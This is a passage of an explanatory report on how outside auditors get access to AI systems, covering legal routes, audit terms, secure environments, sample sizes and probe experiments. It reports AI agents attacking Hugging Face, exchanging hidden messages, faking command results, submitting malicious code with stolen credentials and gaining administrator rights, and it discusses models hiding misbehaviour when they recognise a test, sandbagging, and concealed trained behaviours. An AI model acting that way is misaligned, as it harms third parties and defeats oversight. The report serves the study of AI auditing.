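TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The European Commission's delegated regulation largely answers this objection for non-public data. It says that Article 40 legally obliges companies to share the data specified in a reasoned request, and the GDPR allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation. Researchers still need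 their own legal basis and must show that they have assessed the risks to users.

Trade secrets are a fair reason to control how a researcher sees the data, but a poor reason to refuse access altogether. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically lead to refusal, though they can justify tighter conditions, such as a non-disclosure agreement. If a platform says a request would expose a vulnerability, the regulator must consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the access conditions already reduce it enough. Similarly, under the AI Act, regulators may access source code only as a last resort and are bound by confidentiality.

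The security objection is strongest for systems that people have a reason to cheat. Someone who knew exactly how a fraud model worked might adjust the answers on her forms to avoid detection. The objection is much weaker when her score is raised by her sex and her children, which she can hardly change, and weaker still once the city has stopped using the model.

The safeguards can also make research harder to do and to check. According to Bruns, applicants for non-public data must meet professional information-security standards. A large university can probably do this more easily than a small institute. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that contracts will also generally prevent researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, so peer reviewers could not rerun the analysis. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting a second vetted team check the results in the same secure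 environment, though this would require another application.

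## Access granted by the company: terms, secure environments and auditors on site

The legal routes give outside researchers almost no chance of examining an unreleased model or the logs of what it did inside the company that built it. Auditors usually have to ask the company for this access, and it can refuse or set conditions.

The terms of access can determine much of an audit's result before any work begins. The company and the auditor have to agree on the scope, meaning the questions the auditor may answer, and on the period the audit covers. If that period begins in July, the auditor can't report on what a model did in May. They must also agree on which records the company will provide and who picks them, whether the auditor can query the models or only read about them, how much computing power the auditor gets, and which employees the auditor can question.

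Companies usually want to read the report before publication too. They will find it hard to suppress an embarrassing finding if they can remove only trade secrets, but they have far more power if they can remove anything non-public, because nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public.

In early 2026, the testing organisation METR agreed to let companies approve which of their non-public information it could disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave it access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, obtained the company's approval for disclosures, and then wrote the public report. The public learned more than it otherwise would have, but readers can't tell how much stayed in the private reports.

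### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so mostly to find out how the exercise would be scored. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages.

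OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was on contract to METR. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing.

The two sides agreed on seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked to add the last question.

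OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators could not examine either.

OpenAI planned for two days on site but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

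On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, with the agents' written reasoning, and about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. The investigators also received a copy of the agents' main message board. Its roughly 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

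The investigators used the message board to check whether they had enough transcripts. If the transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved, they should nearly always be able to find the agent that wrote a randomly chosen message. On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those fifteen to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with a much larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

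For two visits, the investigators had been working from a minority of the evidence. They said so in the draft they sent OpenAI on 7 August, and OpenAI responded by providing 1,196 more transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and concluded that the agents in the new set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

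Other auditors could use this test whenever they have two separate records of the same events, but it can't detect anything missing from both. Some agents communicated outside the main board, and their messages could not have been in the sample, although METR thinks there were few of them. OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. They could have deleted messages, though METR saw no sign that they had succeeded and thought it unlikely.

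At least 96 of the transcripts contained command results that the agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a skilful fake would be harder to find.

**Computing.** METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. OpenAI at first capped its use at 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the cap to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. The cap limited how many searches the investigators could run, because they had to reread all 1,300 transcripts for each new behaviour they searched for. If the average transcript was five million tokens long (METR says many ran to "many millions"), each reading would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the first cap and 16 minutes at the last. With two days on site, the first cap would have allowed only a handful of searches.

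OpenAI also had to switch off some of its models' safety filters for them, because the filters block requests related to hacking and at first hindered an investigation into it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the exercise with, say, different instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, so the report is much stronger on what happened than on why. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask OpenAI staff to retrieve data.

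The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

The agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, and the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

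Worse, about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had just cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. METR found no lies by the model but could not rule them out, and was not confident that it would have noticed them. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a different company's model read a random sample of the same transcripts and comparing the results, though this would not help if both models made the same kind of mistake.

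OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. A statement at the top of the report would warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important that the text did not acknowledge, and the published statement says it had not. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so many of the others are paraphrased.

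OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four occasions before publication. Some of the resulting edits went beyond confidentiality and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

### Whether the terms were acceptable

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only a narrow set of questions and kept the power to edit the answers, yet could still take credit for an independent investigation. After an aircraft crash, by contrast, the airline can't decide which hours of the flight investigators may examine. The critics also pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back.

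METR argues that bringing in independent researchers early, while the company is still investigating, is very valuable and that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. It says that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming during an unusually busy period and that OpenAI shared additional data on several occasions. On 3 August the investigators proposed collecting a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling the data would have taken substantial additional time. METR stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

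METR also admitted that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. This is more worrying than the redactions, because METR acknowledges the important redactions in the report, but a reader can't see where an investigator chose a milder word.

The report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another business and almost none considering telling a human, so it is still hard to dismiss as publicity for the company. It is good evidence on the seven questions, but the terms excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether it handled the incident well, so the report is not evidence of either.

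METR had said in July that a fuller investigation of such an incident could also ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. To answer these questions, investigators would probably need records from outside the chosen dates, the training history, and a working copy of the model to experiment on.

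### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such an evaluator could in principle notice trouble before it leads to an incident. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, says outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal model, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument holds regardless.

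In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Neither pledge settled what the evaluators could publish or what would happen if they disagreed with the company.

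More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, proposed five conditions on 18 September 2026 in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control their own reports. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering finding. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

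Some signatories lead groups that could expect to do this work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's members are closely tied to the industry and to the same charitable funders. Both points are reasons to examine the evaluators' interests, but they don't make the five conditions less sensible.

Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, provided it has an end date.

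On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce, the lab that makes Docent, has published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

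| Subject | What the letter asks for | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable work | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited check for a few kinds of sensitive information | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
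| Money | No reward that depends on the findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and can hear complaints directly |

The terms on money and the board are fairly close to the letter's, but the terms on access are not. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because an internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce can still publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

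METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months to test specific claims, such as that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. One clear attempt would disprove that claim, but supporting it would take records of nearly all internal use. A narrow scope therefore makes the claim much harder to support than to disprove.

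Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless or mistaken remark, but OpenAI can also withhold confirmation of an accurate one. Apollo can tell readers when that happens.

Researchers quickly complained that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The disagreement shows why the company and the auditor should write down which models, dates and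 records the audit covers before the work starts.

Even full employee-level access would not have let METR query the main model in the July incident if OpenAI's own researchers could not use it.

Anthropic, for its part, announced plans for METR to review incidents involving its own models in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### Secure environments

Companies worry that an auditor will leak a model's weights or a customer's conversations, or have them stolen. A secure environment reduces that risk because the material never leaves it.

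In the simplest arrangement, the auditor works in a room at the company, on the company's computers, and the data stay on its network. She also writes her notes there, and the company checks them before they leave. METR's investigators drafted part of their report at OpenAI, which sent the draft to the investigators' own accounts the next morning. An auditor on site can follow up anything odd immediately and ask employees about it. But the company may be able to see every search she makes, and she can't rerun an analysis after she leaves. Some figures in METR's report come from earlier, smaller sets of transcripts because the investigators did not have time to repeat the work on the full set.

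With remote execution, the auditor sends her code to the data. For example, an auditor might want to know how often a chatbot's self-harm filter ran before and after an update. The company first gives her a description of its logs and some invented records in the same format. She writes a program that counts the filter's uses and tests it on the invented records. The company checks that the program does only this, runs it on the real logs, and sends her the two counts.

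Results need careful checking, because even counts can reveal very private facts about a person. If an auditor finds that 412 users in a town triggered the filter, but only 411 when she leaves out one person, she has learned that this person triggered it. The company can refuse to release such closely related counts or add a little random noise to each one.

OpenMined, a non-profit, builds open-source software for external audits. Outside researchers have used it to study social-media recommendation systems through the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online.

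Remote execution works well when the auditor already knows what to count. It would have worked badly for the July investigation, because the investigators did not know in advance that agents had been faking command results, so nobody would have written a program to count the fakes. Remote execution also shows the company exactly what the auditor is looking for, and she has to trust that the company ran her program on the real logs.

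Protected hardware can deal with part of that problem. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The auditor and the company first agree on the program. The chip loads it and issues a signed statement containing the program's hash, which both sides check against the agreed version. The company then sends in its encrypted model, the auditor sends in her encrypted test questions, and the program releases only the agreed scores. The company never sees the questions, so it can't train its model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

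Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The signed statement shows which program ran, but showing that the company supplied the same model its customers use requires a separate proof.

### The auditor's own security

An auditor who works from her own office has to protect what the company gives her. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year, which show how this protection can fail.

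In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. A METR researcher had put an AI-written application online, and a flaw in it had silently disabled the login check. Over three weeks, the attackers used credits worth about $600,000, one and a half times what METR spent on the whole OpenAI investigation. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use enormous amounts of computing and because it received no bill for the free credits.

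In May another group probed METR's systems, apparently hoping to reach unreleased models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished test data accessible. The viewer's database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR found no evidence that the attackers had used the bug.

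METR sorts its data into four classes: published material, data and keys for public models, data and keys for private models, and highly sensitive information such as training methods or release dates. It keeps the last two behind internal barriers. These barriers protect only data that someone has classified correctly, a weakness shown by the May bug.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, added spending alerts and made its passwords and keys expire sooner. It also showed the disclosure to several AI companies before publishing it and changed some wording in response. A three-person university team could hardly afford the same protection. For a small auditor, working in a room at the company may be the only safe way to see sensitive material, although the company then controls the computers the auditor uses.

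## How much access, data and computing an audit needs

METR had to settle its questions, dates and computing with OpenAI before it knew what it would find in the records. An auditor in that position can't ask for as much access as possible, because access weakens the company's security and takes up staff time, and some questions need very little of it. She can at least calculate in advance how many answers she needs to collect.

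### How many answers are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice to 10% of tenants with one kind of name and 12% of tenants with another. The standard formula for the number of answers an auditor needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The square brackets come to 0.1956 and the squared gap to 0.0004, so she needs about 3,840 answers per group.

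The number of answers an auditor needs depends most on the size of the gap between the groups she is comparing. To tell a rate of 10% from 20%, she needs only about 200 answers per group, but to tell 10% from 11%, she needs almost 15,000.

She also needs more answers if she makes several comparisons. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, she should expect about one false alarm even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the number of answers she needs from 3,840 to about 7,300 per group. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates the sample size and applies a slightly less strict correction to every comparison, including those an auditor might prefer to leave out.

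The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question usually resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual adjustment from survey research, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). With five answers per question and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the auditor needs 11,520 answers per group instead of 3,840.

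Those 11,520 answers come from 2,304 questions, so repeating questions helps an auditor who has too few. But with a ρ of 0.5, she needs at least 1,920 questions, however often she repeats them. The usual formulas also become unreliable when there are few questions. *GYROval* puts the minimum at about 50 clusters of related answers, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

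Matched pairs are a much better way to save queries. The tenant audit described earlier used 200 questions, two names and five repeats, or 2,000 queries. If each name had its own set of questions, an audit of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.5 percentage points or more, assuming an error rate near 10% and a ρ of 0.5. Because the audit used the same questions for both names, differences in difficulty cancel out, and the smallest detectable gap falls to about 2.7 points, provided the name has much the same effect on every question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the same kind of pairing in its sample-size formula for comparing two language models.

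Five repeats are too few to give a reliable result for one particular question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, calculates that five repeats detect even a large difference only 15% to 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 15 to 25 repeats.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures matter even if they happen once in 10,000 conversations, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user. An auditor may run thousands of trials and see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

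p = 3 ÷ n

By the "rule of three", an auditor who sees no failures in 30,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that handles ten million conversations a day could still fail in about 1,000 of them. If the auditor sees a single failure in the 30,000 trials, the limit rises to about 1 in 6,300. If her scoring method misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.

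The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones she tested. A model that fails only after a particular phrase will pass 30,000 trials if none of them contains that phrase.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Without further assumptions, auditors cannot guarantee how a black-box system will behave from any finite number of queries. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the system's internals.

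With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the chance of a failure, and keep making the most promising changes. This finds failures that a person would be very unlikely to think of, including failures triggered by text that looks like nonsense. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on commercial chatbots began as white-box attacks on downloadable models, and also worked on the commercial ones. This supports their case for white-box methods, but it also means outsiders can sometimes use them without the company's permission.

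White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. By querying it, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With access to its activations, she can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a weak classifier could miss information that the activations contain.

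Retraining reveals abilities that a company has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters a great deal if the weights might leak or customers can retrain the model, but less for an audit of what today's users see.

Some problems are easier to find by examining the training data than by testing the model. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Auditors who know which tests the company has already run can spend their time on different ones.

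Cen and Alur call black-box access only the necessary minimum, but they argue that it works with any kind of model and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The second claim is too strong for an auditor who uses a programming interface, as Kirgis and colleagues showed when they compared such an interface with ChatGPT's website.

### Information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator needs access to the model, information about it and time to use both. They combine these three into access levels.

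| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Topics covered in training, hidden instructions, safety measures, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | AL1 plus word probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's data and the safety filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in abilities |
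| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, more flexible retraining and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, but accept that others may read the Code differently.

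Even AL1, the level labelled black-box, gives auditors far more access than a paying customer gets. Ordinary ChatGPT users cannot switch off its safety filters or query a version without safety training. Two auditors can therefore both report "black-box access" but have had very different chances of finding a dangerous ability.

The time limit may be the most useful part of the proposal. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to run tests they already have, and they may be unable to repeat a test that breaks or read any extra documents they are given.

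Charnock and colleagues say that one kind of access generally can't replace another. For example, a hidden trigger may remain very hard to find from outside even if the evaluator has all the training data. But they describe a case where deeper access partly makes up for a lack of time. If a model answers "yes" to a question 3% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers must ask hundreds of times to estimate that rate, while one who sees word probabilities can get it by asking once. In the tenant example, seeing word probabilities would reduce the queries needed per group from 3,840 to 1,920, provided the chatbot's mistake came down to a single word.

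The same probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and internal design, so revealing them is a risk for the company. Charnock and colleagues still judge that the leading companies could clearly provide AL2 by using controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

### Models that recognise a test

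The sample-size calculations also assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators can no longer assume this for the most capable models.

In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing the passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised could therefore have made it look much better behaved than it was. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because that access doesn't allow editing a model's reasoning.

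Reading the reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found unstated recognition in the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model put in writing.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's activations, its raw reasoning and versions with fewer safety restrictions, and to be able to retrain the model. Some companies can also suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Otherwise, an outsider's test would be less realistic than the company's own. It is hard for a company to refuse this on grounds of cost, since it has already built the method.

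Apollo would use this access itself, but its experiment is still good evidence that recognising tests hid some of o3's misbehaviour. The evidence that activations reliably reveal this recognition is weaker, because nobody knows how often the model really recognised a test, so the 6.5% can't be checked. Suppressing a signal also changes the model, which may then behave in ways users would never see.

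### Measuring what each resource is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far one resource can replace another. They set up audits whose correct answers they already knew, then simultaneously varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the amount of computing.

The researchers used a probe in place of the auditor. The probe was a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's final output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured computing by the size of the probe. They trained 64 probes for each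 combination and tested them on examples the probes had not been trained on. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, access and queries could substitute for each other.

In the fairness experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and used probes to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

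Queries matter here for the same reason as in the sample-size formula. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The benefit of more computing is less convincing, because an auditor could subtract one average from the other with almost no computing, whereas the probe had to learn how to estimate the gap. The probe's input also grew with the number of queries, so with 100 queries the smallest probes had layers only one unit wide.

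**Swapped answers.** In this task, a dishonest developer receives one input but returns the model's answer to another, and the probe has to detect the swap. The test again used small classifiers, about 1,500 in total. Goyal and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 equals random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

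When the probe was given only the label, it scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing. On average, the raw score behind the label added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers chose substitute inputs that gave the opposite label with about the same confidence. When they tried a cruder swap that ignored confidence, they could detect it nearly perfectly from the raw score alone. They had also trained the probe on about 1,000 other models with known swaps, which a real auditor would rarely have.

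The third task was to detect lies, using four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not those instructions, and the probe classified the reply as a lie or not. The table gives the AUROC of the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

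| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without any. The other five layers added little, and a probe 25 times larger improved results by at most 0.035. For the Mistral model, however, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave better results than 100 with one.

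When lies are rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can flag far more honest replies than lies. Suppose 100 replies in 100,000 are lies, and the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. If the detector is set to catch 80 of the lies, it will also flag about 2,000 honest replies.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, it fell to about 0.5 for two of the three models tested. On average, training on more transcripts made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. They had probably learned, in part, to recognise a model that had been told to lie. An auditor who buys a lie detector with a score of 0.99 should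 ask which kinds of lie it was tested on.

### How far these results apply

Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same resources. The same caveat applies to their comparisons, since a better black-box method could narrow the gap.

In one transcript from the lie-detection task, for example, a model claims that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. Anyone with an encyclopedia could tell from the text alone that this is false, but the text-only probe worked from compressed word counts and couldn't look anything up. Because the honest replies in this dataset were correct and the lies were incorrect, an auditor who checked the facts should classify nearly all of them correctly without access to hidden layers. Hidden layers would be more useful where the auditor can't check the answer, such as when a model says it doesn't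 know something, but that is one of the kinds of lie on which the probes did much worse.

The fairness and swapping results come from tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and nobody has shown that the same amounts of access or data would suit a real hiring product. The ordering is more believable than the exact figures, because an auditor measuring a model's outputs mainly needs more of them, while one who suspects the outputs are false needs something else to compare them with.

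The probe's size also accounts for only a small part of an auditor's computing bill. Running about 5,400 short transcripts through the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took two high-end processors a little over half an hour. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to search much longer transcripts repeatedly at OpenAI. An auditor should estimate how long the records are and how many times she will search them before she agrees to a cap on computing.

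### Searching for planted flaws

Goyal and colleagues used probes to look for known targets. Auditing games are closer to a real investigation, because one team plants a flaw in a model and another searches for it without knowing how the first team did it. Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which a team with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only a programming interface did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so this result alone doesn't show which of them made the difference.

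In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team of auditors more access partway through a test of whether they could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and had to say which. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, query the models and inspect activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models.

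In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

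For some audits this may not matter. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to measure its full ability, which retraining may well reveal. Finding out whether the model was hiding that ability requires better evidence. Taylor and colleagues warn against calculating success rates from a single team and so few models. Their models were also deliberately difficult, and black-box methods mostly worked in an easier practice game.

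*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, with an AI agent as the investigator. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

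With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box method, raised this to 58.0%. A second model wrote many varied openings, and the model under test continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit but made little difference on some harder ones. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

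The choice of scenarios also mattered. The agent's overall success rate was 30.9% when it received summaries of conversations produced by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, with the tool's standard scenarios. This was slightly worse than with chat alone. But the agent identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. The standard scenarios didn't cover many of the other behaviours.

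Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator agent failed to use. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable model or an experienced person might learn more from the same white-box access.

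## Checking that the evidence comes from the system people use

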